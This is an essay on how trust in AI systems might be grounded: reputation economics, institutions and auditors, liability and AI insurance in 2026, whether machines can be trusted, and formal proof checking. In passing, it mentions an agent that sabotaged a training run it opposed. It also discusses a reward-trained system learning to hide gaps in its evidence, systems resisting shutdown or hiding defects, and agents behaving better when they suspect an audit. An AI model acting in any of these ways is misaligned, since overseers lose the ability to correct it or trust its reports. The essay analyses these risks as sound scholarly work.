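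Part of O'Neill's complaint was that record-keeping took time from patients and pupils, but an AI agent can write a tamper-evident record of an action in a few milliseconds. Automatic logging does not remove the incentive to look good in the record, however, and an auditor with more records may be no better at interpreting them. Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, warns that the algorithms behind new audit technology "remain beyond auditability and human comprehension", and urges the profession to keep auditing centred on people and dialogue.

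Outsiders sometimes have a good claim to oversee experts, even if this limits the experts' freedom. Nguyen's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its developers had to decide whether to use data on income and social background, which would make the predictions more accurate but might lead courts to treat poorer defendants more harshly. Skill in machine learning does not make anyone an authority on fairness. Similarly, a patient knows better than his doctor how he would weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. The case for leaving experts alone is weakest where a decision depends on values on which they have no special expertise, and developers of AI systems make many such decisions.

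O'Neill proposed reforming accountability so that professionals would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence, instead of reporting a standard set of indicators. This would still be an audit, but the auditors would use professional judgement to assess professional judgement. It should distort work less, because a knowledgeable reviewer is harder to impress with good-looking numbers. It would probably cost more per case, and it would not satisfy someone who distrusts the whole profession. Nguyen points out that one philosophy department can assess another's students, but that this will not reassure a legislator who thinks all philosophy is worthless.

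### What a good name is worth

A professional who must answer for advice may take more care over it. In *Trust Me*, a teacher of legal ethics expects AI to do much of lawyers' knowledge-based work, but says one thing lawyers could still offer is to stand behind the advice and share the moral weight of a hard decision. The essay means a feeling of responsibility, as distinct from legal liability. Some clients may well value that. But a client cannot see what his lawyer feels, and the essay gives no evidence that lawyers who feel responsible give better advice. If the AI system knows more law than the lawyer does, her support may also be weak evidence that its advice is correct.

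In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, the economists Klein and Leffler (1981) assumed that no court would enforce a promise of quality and that managers did not value honesty for its own sake. They concluded that a seller would then keep its promise only if it expected to earn more from future customers than it could gain by cheating present ones.

Suppose that a good name earns a professional a premium of π a year above her costs. By cheating once, for example by billing for a review she never did, she can gain g. Let q be the probability that clients find out, in which case she loses the premium from next year onwards. A payment next year is worth less to her than the same payment now, and the discount factor δ, a number below 1, measures how much less. The future premiums she puts at risk are therefore worth

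δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1−δ)

On average, cheating costs her q times this amount, so honesty pays when

q × δπ/(1−δ) ≥ g

If π is 100 and δ is 0.9, her reputation is worth 900. If she can gain 300 by cheating, honesty pays only when the chance of being caught is at least one third. The threshold is the same if she plans to cheat every year, because she faces the same choice each time.

Klein and Leffler found that reputation does not guarantee honesty, even if every customer learns of any cheating by the next period. If competition drives the price down to cost, the seller makes no profit from future sales and has nothing to lose, so cheating is always more profitable. To keep sellers honest, customers must pay more than the work costs, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". They found the idea in Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that people pay more to those they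 must trust, such as goldsmiths and physicians. A client who always chooses the cheapest adviser may therefore be removing the adviser's reason to be honest.

Spending that a seller cannot recover also gives buyers a reason to trust the seller. In a competitive market, sellers spend the premium on things like an expensive sign, which is worthless to anyone else if customers leave. A doctor's years of training can work similarly, because they lose much of their value if nobody will consult her. On this account, her training is a reason to trust her honesty as well as her competence.

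The client in this model is relying on the professional's self-interest, with no assumption that she means him well. Nothing in the calculation requires a human being, so it could apply equally to a company that sells AI advice. How well it works depends on the numbers, and the table varies one feature of the example at a time:

| Change to the example | Lowest q at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
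| None | 33% |
| Competition halves the premium to 50 | 67% |
| Clients take five years longer to find out | 56% |
| Honest suppliers also have a 5% chance each year of losing their good name through bad luck | 53% |
| The good name will last only one more year | None, because only 90 is at stake |

Credence goods do badly on several of these counts. Klein and Leffler's buyers discover a product's quality by using it, which buyers of credence goods often can't do. The premium needed to keep the adviser honest would be 667 a year with q at 5%, and 3,333 with q at 1%. Patients may also blame a careful doctor for a bleed that nobody could have foreseen. If they can't judge the advice, they are likely to judge what they can see, such as a confident manner or a short wait. Professionals then have reason to work on those instead, so reputation can distort work just as audit can. The accounting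 firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite having a famous name.

Klein and Leffler also considered a seller whose career has a known end. In her last year, a professional has no future premium to lose, so she will cheat, and clients who know this will pay no premium that year. She then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Reputation still deters cheating if clients know that she will retire some day but don't know when.

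An AI company that replaces its model every few months can still pass this test if customers attach reputation to the company rather than to each model. A model that had to earn its own reputation would be replaced too soon. In the example, a good name must last about four more years for honesty to be more profitable than cheating, even if clients are certain to discover any cheating. Klein and Leffler argued that when buyers punish a firm's whole product line for one bad product, everything the firm stands to lose guarantees the quality of each product. A company that expects to sell many future models then has a strong reason not to cheat on the current one.

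Frequent replacement still weakens the incentive by making faults harder to identify. By the time a hospital notices that a model's advice caused extra strokes, the company may have withdrawn the model and can say, perhaps truthfully, that the new one is better. But thousands of clinics may use the same model, and together they could spot a pattern that no single patient of one doctor would see. If they share what they find, q could be higher for an AI company than for a doctor.

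Replacing an AI model does more damage to reputation as a source of information. A surgeon's twenty-year record is about roughly the same person who will operate tomorrow, whereas an AI company's record is about models it no longer sells. The new model may be better at most things but worse at advising on blood thinners, and an honest company might not know this. The company's reputation gives clients some reason to believe it tested the model carefully, but they would still need the test results to know how good the model is.

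The party that cuts corners may also not bear the loss. Klein and Leffler noted that independent shops can spoil a manufacturer's product without owning a share in its brand. Similarly, a software firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's model can skimp on testing while patients blame the model's developer. An employee who approves a risky release may have moved to another firm before the damage appears.

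Klein and Leffler thought other safeguards could sometimes be cheaper than reputation. They expected enforceable contracts to work better where a third party can easily specify and measure quality. Where contracts are expensive and the temptation to cheat is large, government minimum standards may cost less than the premium needed to keep suppliers honest. But a regulator also has to define good performance and make the penalty for falling short large enough to deter suppliers. They suggested that regulators might have to create something for suppliers to lose, for instance by restricting entry to the market or by demanding a deposit that a dishonest supplier would forfeit.

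## The case that institutions make trust possible

On a third view, institutions let strangers depend on one another, for example by licensing who may enter a market or by holding a deposit that a dishonest supplier would forfeit. Few drivers who cross a bridge know its engineers or have read its inspection records. They count on building codes, inspectors and courts to have made the engineers careful, much as a patient counts on medical schools and licensing boards. If this is right, people need not choose between trusting a design and trusting somebody's judgement, because institutions give strangers their reason to trust either.

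### Three sources of trust

The sociologist Lynne Zucker studied how trust changed in the American economy between 1840 and 1920. She identified three sources of trust, which Möllering (2005) summarises in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*. The first is past dealings, either a person's own or those they have heard about. The second is shared characteristics, such as family background or ethnicity, which lead people to expect that they see things alike. The third is institutions, such as professions, banks and legal regulation.

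The man with the irregular heartbeat may trust his doctor because he has seen her for twenty years or because she comes from his village. If he collapses in a foreign city, neither reason applies to the doctor who treats him, but he will probably accept the treatment anyway. Zucker argued that Americans increasingly needed institutions over the period because immigration, long-distance trade and the rapid turnover of firms had left them dealing with strangers.

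AI systems also leave people more dependent on institutions for trust. Past dealings with a model are a weaker guide once its developer has replaced it, and a model has no community background, though it can imitate the manner of someone who has one. In Zucker's account, institutions mainly establish what each side can expect, and punishing people who fall short is secondary. A patient knows roughly what a doctor should do, such as asking about his other medicines and keeping his secrets. It is much less settled whether the patient should treat an AI system's advice like a leaflet, a nurse's opinion or a specialist's.

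### Who guards the guardians

Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, asked how people control those who act for them when the two sides have no personal tie. To control a doctor by contract, a patient would have to know enough medicine to specify what the doctor should do and to check that she had done it. People who can do neither depend on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust. Professional codes replace the contract, licensing boards and inspectors replace personal acquaintance, and insurers pay when the other guardians fail.

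But the guardians are also strangers with expertise the patient lacks, so they have to be trusted too. An accounting firm that earns half its revenue from one client may be unable to afford an honest report on it. Some swindlers seek inspection because a pass attracts customers. Shapiro describes share frauds in which the sellers told investors that an insurance company protected their money. The insurer was a shell company, often run by the swindlers themselves, with a logo much like that of the federal agency that insures bank deposits.

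This is O'Neill's regress again, but institutions don't have to rely on a single chain of checkers. Shapiro observes that several guardians usually watch the same relationship from different positions. In the stock market they include regulators, the exchanges, auditors, lawyers looking for someone to sue, and insurers. An investor then doesn't have to trust any one of them completely, as long as they are unlikely to fail together. As with a second reviewer of AI output, this depends on their independence, and Shapiro warns that when guardians rely on each other, one failure can set off many.

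Möllering describes another way to avoid Shapiro's regress, from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In Luhmann's account, people need to trust only that a system's controls work, not the system as a whole. The regress starts only if they respond to every doubt by adding another control, and in practice most people stop once the system seems to be working. That plausibly describes how people behave, but it does not show that they stop in the right place, and the investors reassured by the fake insurer stopped too soon.

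Shapiro conceded that the paper was very general, and left open why people so rarely abuse trust when they have many opportunities to do so. This is a difficulty for the institutional view, because if guardians are as fallible as Shapiro says and abuse is still rare, then conscience, habit or reputation must be preventing some of it.

### Rules that the public can see enforced

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply the institutional view to AI. They point out that most people do not choose AI systems: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." A job applicant may never learn that a program rejected her. Knowles and Richards argue that because people cannot assess each system they meet, they form an attitude to "AI-as-an-institution", meaning all the rules around AI and the means of enforcing them.

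One argument, which borrows from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, is that institutions need signs that people recognise, as they recognise a doctor's white coat, along with norms and authorities with the power to punish those who break them. The punishment has to be visible, because rules that people can break freely lose their legitimacy.

Some developers publish factsheets about their models, which people have compared to the nutrition labels on food. Knowles and Richards see little reason to think that ordinary people could use them. They argue that this documentation should be for expert auditors with legal powers, and that the public needs to know that those auditors exist and act. They want regulators and companies to announce when they withdraw a harmful system, and to build a body of precedents, like case law, on which systems deserve trust. They also suggest that explaining a model's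 workings to the public could reduce trust, by implying that people must understand the model to be safe from it.

The argument is theoretical, and Knowles and Richards did not test whether announcing failures makes people more or less trusting. Enforcement can also be visible without being effective. A regulator could punish a few notorious companies but miss most of the dangerous systems, and the public might be reassured and trust AI more even though it was no more trustworthy.

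Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, similarly criticises European Union rules for presenting a declaration of conformity as a mark of trustworthiness without defining trust. Where companies assess themselves, users "will simply have to trust providers and third-parties". Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, agree that people trust a combination of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms, and never an AI system alone, but they deny that compliance with rules produces trust. People whom institutions have spied on or discriminated against may reasonably distrust an AI system that meets every standard, because trust in the system depends on trust in the institutions behind it.

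### Who bears the consequences

Punishment deters only those with something to lose, and an AI agent, as DeBardeleben points out, has no career to damage. A person knows before acting that the institution can take away her authority, and that knowledge influences her decision. When engineers retrain an agent after a failure, they are repairing a product, not holding someone to account. The consequences therefore fall on the people and organisations around the agent, and nothing like a person's fear of a penalty influences the agent when it selects an action.

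DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. The argument does not depend on people being more reliable than machines, or on whether AI systems are conscious. Making an agent better at predicting the results of its actions would not help, because an agent rewarded for finishing a task could use better predictions to find shortcuts whose harms appear later.

People often offer one of four different things as a solution to this problem, and DeBardeleben separates them. Applied to the clinic, the distinctions look like this:

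| Mechanism | What it acts on | Example at the clinic | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Training makes the system less likely to recommend an unsafe dose | The system still has no stake in the outcome |
| Accountability | A person with authority | A pharmacist who approves drafts carelessly may lose her licence | It does not carry over to a system with nothing to lose |
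| Liability | The organisation that sells or uses the system | The clinic pays an injured patient | It reaches the system only through the clinic's choices |
| Structural trust | The arrangements around the system | The system can only draft, and someone else approves | It does not make the system a responsible party |

"Structural trust" is a slightly misleading name, because it refers to a set of controls, not an attitude. Separating it from other mechanisms is still useful, because success with one is easily mistaken for success with another. DeBardeleben's example is Anthropic's launch of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Although the company reported little misaligned behaviour, it gave Mythos, the less restricted model, only to approved users, because its hacking ability could do serious damage.

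An obvious reply is that regulators and courts hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible for an autopilot, not the autopilot itself, and passengers are still willing to fly. DeBardeleben calls this partly right, but answers that liability has to lead to preventive controls before the agent acts. Otherwise it determines who pays for an accident without helping to prevent it.

That answer concedes a lot. A manufacturer that expects to pay for crashes has good reason to install the controls, so liability and controls are parts of one solution. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that an autopilot does a narrow job that its makers can describe and test, while an agent told to rescue a failed simulation chooses among actions that nobody listed in advance. The missing deterrent matters most for that kind of work, but it is hard to say how much. DeBardeleben admits that the pressure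 on people is often weak and does not estimate how much misconduct it prevents.

Another reply is that future AI systems might care about staying in operation or keeping a good reputation, and so respond to penalties. DeBardeleben accepts this is possible, but says most systems in use have no lasting preferences about their own future. Any continuity between tasks usually comes from the software around the model. Creating such preferences could also backfire, since a system that wanted to keep its authority might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

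Human professionals have the same failing. Shapiro notes that heavier liability leads them to order unnecessary tests and to shield themselves from bad news. Societies accept this because they have no way to make a surgeon indifferent to her career. Developers may be able to build AI systems without that kind of self-interest, and it seems unwise to give the systems a motive for cover-ups so that penalties can deter them.

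### How liability and insurance put a price on risk

If penalties can't deter the agent, they have to deter the organisation using it, as they can in the earlier example of the clinic. Each check of the AI system's output costs the clinic 50 and prevents an average of 80 in losses. If the clinic never has to compensate anyone, patients bear those losses, and the clinic saves 50 by dropping the check. If it must pay for every wrong recommendation that takes effect, each check saves it 80 for the 50 it spends, so it will keep checking without an order from a regulator.

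But injured patients must first discover that the advice was wrong. If a fraction f of them find out and win compensation for their loss, the check saves the clinic f × 80, which covers the cost of 50 only when f is at least 62.5%. For a credence good, f may be far lower. If one injured patient in ten succeeds, the check saves the clinic only 8. A good audit trail could raise f by giving patients' lawyers evidence, so audit records and legal penalties strengthen each other.

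A clinic that could not survive a large claim will buy insurance. Shapiro reports two long-held views of how this affects behaviour, one that insured people grow careless and another that insurers make them more careful by setting standards, inspecting records and charging careful clients less. Either can happen, depending on how the insurer sets its price. Suppose again that every error leads to a claim. Claims then average 100 per case without the check and 20 with it. If the insurer charges every clinic the same and pays claims in full, the clinic gains nothing by checking. If it adds a fifth for its own costs and charges 120 to clinics that don't check and 24 to those that do, checking saves the clinic 96 per case in premiums.

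Outsiders could also learn from such a premium. A patient who cannot judge two AI systems could still see that insurers charge five times as much to cover one of them. This would offer some assurance because the insurers would lose money if their estimate of the risk were wrong.

To set the premium, an insurer has to know how often the system fails and whether many clinics are likely to be affected at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a claim for 1 million. If the clinics fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely face more than twenty. If they all use the same model and fail together, it has a 1% chance each year of owing 1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is 10 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer in its first year. Widespread use of one model helps clinics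 spot its faults but also makes those faults harder to insure.

### Where insurers stood in 2026

Insurers have noticed that one AI fault can cause many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which can turn one defective product into thousands of identical claims before anyone looks. Insurers also have little history of AI losses from which to calculate a premium. For years ordinary business policies covered such losses only because the policies did not mention AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI".

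In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for most American insurers of general business liability, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The widest removes cover for any injury or damage "arising out of" it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower ones, one that applies only to personal and advertising injury and another that applies to bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work. A lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. S&P Global, citing the *Financial Times*, names AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American among the insurers that have asked to limit their liability for AI.

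The phrase "arising out of" will probably cause disputes. If a doctor reads an accurate AI summary and then makes a mistake of her own that injures a patient, it is unclear whether the injury arose out of AI. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reported a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

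Some British insurers now promise AI cover explicitly, while American insurers focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. CFC, for instance, added AI cover to an intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three dedicated AI policies that businesses can buy: Munich Re's guarantees an AI system's performance, Armilla's requires continuing assessments of the model's quality, and Testudo's covers lawsuits over generative AI.

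Armilla's condition is an example of insurance adding control, as Shapiro's second camp would predict. A closer link between standards and insurance appeared in August, when Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reported that Lovable had become the first coding-agent platform certified under AIUC-1, a standard whose certificates come with insurance from the Lloyd's market in London. Ordinary certifiers are paid by the companies they examine, which tempts them to be lenient, but an insurer that has to pay when a certified agent fails has a reason to want the standard strict.

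But an insurer's backing can lead people to stop checking the product themselves. Shapiro describes risky securities whose issuers bought a guarantee from a respectable insurer. Overworked credit analysts looked only at the insurer's name and gave the securities a high rating, and investors lost their money. Buyers of AI agents could rely on a Lloyd's certificate in the same way, particularly while nobody has enough claims data to tell whether certified agents fail less often.

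Many businesses cannot replace the AI cover they are losing. When general policies stopped covering hacking, separate cyber insurance was already on sale. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* cites a report on American building contractors that found no equivalent for AI among insurers operating under state approval. A contractor without cover bears its own losses, which may make it more careful, but if it goes bankrupt, the people it injured may get nothing. Insurance for AI is still mostly a promising idea, and the exclusions suggest that many insurers do not yet think they can price the risk.

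### Six disputed questions

A clinic can keep good records, employ a careful pharmacist and buy insurance, and few supporters of any of the three views would tell it to do only one of these. They disagree about which of them does the real work, and the answer depends on six questions:

1. Can people trust an AI system itself, or can they only rely on it and trust the people and institutions behind it?
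2. Can anyone specify good work well enough in advance for a test or a rule to recognise it?
3. Do audits find the failures that matter, or mainly those that leave a trace in the records?
4. Do personal responsibility and reputation keep professionals careful when clients cannot judge their work?
5. Does human review catch enough of an AI system's errors to be worth what it costs?
6. Do controls strengthen trust by supplying evidence, or weaken it by treating people as though they were dishonest?

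## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which treated the technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it, as something that could deserve trust. One of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called this "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject that conclusion, but they set out the argument for it clearly:

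1. Something is trustworthy only if it has goodwill or other suitable motives towards the person trusting it, or keeps to moral obligations.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

This means that asking whether to trust an AI system is what philosophers call a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is. It does not mean that AI systems are untrustworthy in the way a swindler is.

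Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by examining three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, expresses it as a threshold, so that a person trusts a system if they think the probability that it will do the job is at least some minimum. The clinic in the earlier example should stop checking once the error rate falls below 0.625%, so its minimum is 99.375%. Both an AI system and a lift can meet such a threshold, and Ryan concludes that the rational account describes only reliance.

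The other two accounts require more. On the affective account, the trusted party must act out of goodwill towards the truster. On the normative account, it must understand what it owes the truster and be a fit target for blame if it fails. Ryan argues that nothing matters to an AI system, because it feels nothing, and that blame for its failures belongs to the people who develop and use it. Ryan gives the example of an employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. Staff who know this can predict his behaviour accurately, but they do not trust him.

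Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have a duty to defer to them. Patients who used to trust a doctor's judgement will then be relying on a machine, and Hatherley thinks they will have lost something valuable even if their treatment improves.

### Whether trust needs a motive

If trust broadly means willingness to depend on something, the trusted thing needs no motive. Ryan and Hatherley mean something richer by trust, but even that may have a form that people can place in objects.

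In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust in which a person has a settled tendency not to question whether something will do its job. Strong evidence can still override the tendency, but small doubts do not. A novice climber who hangs from a sound rope while worrying about it is relying on it. Nguyen says she trusts it only when, after many practice falls, she stops thinking about the rope and gives her whole attention to the climb.

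Nguyen's best evidence comes from a car crash. After another driver swerved across the road and hit Nguyen head-on, Nguyen could no longer drive without suspicion. It is natural to call this a loss of trust, even though Nguyen depended on other drivers as much as before and thought just as well of their intentions.

The usual objection is Baier's point that people feel let down by people but only disappointed by things. Nguyen replies that people also speak of betrayal when their memory fails or their hands shake, because they had made these part of how they act, and that they can do the same with a phone or a rope. This explains the feeling but doesn't show that the phone has done anything wrong, and Nguyen does not claim that it has. He presents unquestioning trust as one form among others and allows for a form that depends on motives. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further by treating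 trust in people, objects and one's own senses as a basic stance that comes before any justified belief.

Nguyen also cites O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism alone. But a professional still has duties, so this example counts against the affective account but not the normative one. The premise that trust needs a motive or a duty therefore holds for one familiar kind of trust but not for another.

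### Whether AI systems lack motives

Ryan limits the argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. Zanotti and colleagues simply assume that the systems of 2023 had no motives. Neither position settles much about today's agents, which may both write code and compare mortgages. Some developers also train their models on written statements of values, such as honesty and concern for the user, and such a model will readily generate text saying that it cares about the man with the irregular heartbeat.

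That statement is weak evidence, because the training would teach the model to say it whether or not it changed anything else. Hatherley quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who wrote, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve Hardin's interests. But current models are not fully programmed in that sense, and a motive can be real even if it came from training, since people get many of their values from their upbringing.

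Better evidence would come from cases where caring about the patient and pleasing the trainers lead to different advice. A tester could give the clinic's system cases where the clinic earns more from the worse treatment, cases unlike anything in its training, and cases where the system has reason to think that nobody will read its answer. If it recommended what was best for the patient in all of them, a lasting concern for patients would explain its behaviour better than a habit of winning approval. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could find the internal state responsible and show that weakening it made the advice worse for patients. The main difficulty is that a capable system may recognise a test, and the tester would then learn only how it behaves when it suspects one.

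Success would show that the system has a motive, in the sense of a stable state that directs its behaviour towards somebody's benefit. It would not show that the system feels anything, which Ryan's affective account requires. The system would also still have nothing to lose, so the accountability asymmetry would remain and the normative account would probably exclude it too.

Evidence of motives could also be a reason for distrust. In the simulated experiment mentioned earlier, an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. Anyone who takes good behaviour across many situations as a sign of goodwill should be ready to take sabotage as a sign of the opposite.

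### What reliability leaves out

Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" by asking what it is for, without claiming that AI systems have motives. The European guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Only one covers accuracy and resistance to attack, and the others include privacy, fairness and human oversight. The paper's example is software that detects skin cancer. Some of these programs matched or beat doctors in tests, but some did markedly worse on dark skin, and nobody can reconstruct how they reach a diagnosis.

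They conclude that trust in people and trust in AI are different notions with a common core. Both involve vulnerability, and both require more than reliability. If Jessie holds a rickety ladder for a colleague, the colleague needs Jessie to be strong enough and also counts on Jessie's moral obligation not to let go. With an AI system, fairness, openness and oversight take the place of that obligation. Simion and Kelp, as Kara summarises them, similarly propose that an AI system is trustworthy if it reliably does its job within ethically acceptable limits.

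This is a good argument for wanting more than a high test score, but a weaker one for calling the additional requirements trust. A program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, so part of what Zanotti and colleagues want is reliability for everyone. Jessie's obligation gives Jessie a reason to hold on, whereas a fairness requirement gives reasons to the developers rather than the program. "Accurate for all groups, open to inspection and supervised" is a clumsier label than "trustworthy", but it would let a buyer see at once which requirement a system failed to meet.

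### Engineering a response to trust

Chen looks for a position between mere reliance and full trustworthiness, and calls it trust-engineering. It centers on trust-responsiveness, a disposition to treat someone's counting on you as a reason to do what they expect. The philosopher Philip Pettit had argued that people are trust-responsive partly because they want others to think well of them. Chen suggests giving AI systems an equivalent through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. For a credit-scoring system, lenders, economists and government agencies would rate its decisions, and the ratings would form part of the reward.

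A system rewarded for esteem as well as accuracy can learn to hide gaps in its evidence. Suppose the reward is a + w × e, where a is the accuracy score, e is the esteem score, and w is the weight on esteem. A report that includes the fact that an applicant's records are incomplete gets 1.0 for accuracy and 0.6 for esteem. A confident report that leaves this out gets 0.7 and 0.9. The first report's reward is 1.0 + 0.6w and the second's is 0.7 + 0.9w, so the system learns to hide the gap if w is more than 1.

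Chen acknowledges that systems may exploit flaws in their reward, and replies that all AI researchers face this problem. But it is especially serious here, because a system can earn esteem, like reputation, just by appearing to deserve it. The raters Chen names also do not include loan applicants. And Chen says that trust-responsiveness requires conscious awareness that somebody is counting on you, but rewarding a system for good ratings does not give it that awareness. A system trained this way seems rather like Ryan's employer, who behaves well for the sake of the consequences.

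Chen rejects the easier method of giving AI systems the kind of face that people tend to trust. That would increase trust without making the systems more trustworthy. As a fallback, Chen suggests directing trust at the whole "ecosystem" of companies, researchers and users, and Ryan could accept most of that suggestion.

### Choosing a concept

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, suggests that the two sides should stop asking what trust really is and ask which concept of it would be most useful. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help to explain why people cooperate, fit the emotions people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff finds that neither side clearly meets these criteria better. Nguyen's account, for instance, implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, which loses the useful distinction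 between trust and reliance. But an account that limits trust to people does little to explain the difference between using a machine warily and building one's life around it.

That comparison assumes everyone uses the word "trust" in the same way. People may apply it to machines while keeping expectations that suit only people. Ryan fears that companies will benefit, because customers who think of the machine as the trusted party may blame it instead of the company. Experiments cited by Viehoff give this fear some support, since young adults were more likely than older people to attribute responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous. A direct test would describe the same failure to two groups, calling the system "trustworthy" for one and "reliable" for the other, and ask each group who should pay.

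Viehoff replies that the narrow concept also has a drawback, because if people cannot trust machines, they cannot distrust them either. "Unreliable" is not always an adequate substitute. A credit-scoring system may do exactly what the lender wants, every time, at the applicant's expense. The applicant has good reason to be suspicious of the system even though it is reliable.

### A rope, a surgeon and an agent with a bank account

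Viehoff also describes an account by Nickel, on which to trust something is to give it discretion over a matter of value while expecting that it will, and should, serve its purpose. Nickel allows that people can trust an AI system in this sense, but directs blame for its failures at the designers. Applied to three cases, the accounts give different verdicts:

| What trust requires | An old climbing rope | A surgeon known only by a licence number | An AI agent that handles a person's money |
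|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Reliance | Reliance, unless the patient assumes goodwill | Reliance on the agent, perhaps trust in the company |
| A duty | Reliance | Trust | Reliance on the agent, perhaps trust in the company |
| Not questioning (Nguyen) | Trust, once the climber stops worrying | Trust, if the patient stops worrying | Trust, if the owner stops checking |
| Giving discretion (Nickel) | Reliance | Trust | Trust in the agent, with blame for the designers |
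| Reliability plus ethical safeguards (Zanotti and colleagues) | Reliance | Trust between people | A separate kind of trust, if the safeguards exist |

Nguyen's rope example shows that trusting a maker does not settle every question about its product. A rope from an honest manufacturer may have frayed since the climber bought it, so she has to consider its history too. Ryan could call this a question about reliability, but the climber would inspect the rope either way. The same question can apply to AI agents, because an agent that has spent a month reading strangers' emails may not behave like the copy its developer tested.

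The surgeon is a harder case for those who insist that trust depends on motives. The patient knows nothing about her character and is confident because she is licensed. If she is careful because she fears losing her licence, she resembles Ryan's employer, and the patient is only relying on her. The same is true of any professional who stays honest to protect a profitable reputation. A strict motive test would therefore count many dealings with professionals as reliance, which would narrow the contrast between professionals and machines. The surgeon would still differ from a machine in that she owes the patient something and he can blame her if she fails him. Hatherley also distinguishes trust between persons from "social" trust in a hospital or in medicine generally, and sets social trust aside, but it may be most of what this patient has.

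The agent with access to a bank account fits Nickel's view best, because it makes choices, whereas a rope only holds or breaks. Its owner can also vary how much discretion it has, for example by capping each payment at 200. Suppose the agent moves her savings into a fund that pays its developer a commission. The developer betrayed her if it planned this. If nobody planned it, and the agent found the fund because training had rewarded it for raising revenue, Ryan would say the developer still broke her trust by failing to put adequate safeguards in place. That seems right, but it means she trusted the developer to control the agent, which the developer may not have known how to do.

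### What depends on the answer

If people can only rely on machines, an AI system needs a sound design, tests and regular inspection, roughly as a rope does. Design and audit might then be enough for the machine, and trust proper would go to the people who make and use it, who have duties and something to lose. Unlike a rope, however, an AI agent might behave better during an inspection than at other times, and it will also encounter situations that nobody tested. Auditors therefore need to find out how it behaves when it does not expect an audit, whether or not anyone would call the cause of any difference a motive.

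Other disagreements remain whether we say "trust" or "reliance". A clinic still has to decide how much evidence it needs before it stops checking, and courts have to decide who pays when an agent does harm that nobody intended. Ryan wants the companies to be responsible even if that slows them down, and Nickel's account shows that someone who thinks people can trust machines could agree. Patients may also disagree about Hatherley's worry. One may want the most accurate diagnosis available, while another may accept a slightly less accurate one from a doctor who knows him and takes responsibility for it.

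## Whether good work can be specified and checked in advance

Patients want evidence that a machine's work is good, whether they trust the machine or only rely on it. In mathematics, a computer can now check a proof completely, regardless of who wrote it. If people could check all professional work this way, the case for engineered trust would be almost conclusive.

### How a proof checker works

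*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most widely adopted program for this.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so let m = 2a and n = 2b. Then

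m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b)

which is also twice a whole number. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, compares each step with the rules of logic and with facts already proved. It accepts the theorem only if every step follows. If the author slips and writes 2(a − b), no rule allows that step, and the kernel rejects the proof.

Subramanian's *Lean* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the design of the Lean proof assistant as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The check does not depend on how the proof was found, so a proof that passes is as valid as one by a famous mathematician, even if an AI system tried a million bad ideas before finding it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who thinks mathematicians most like being able to work together "even with people that they never met before".

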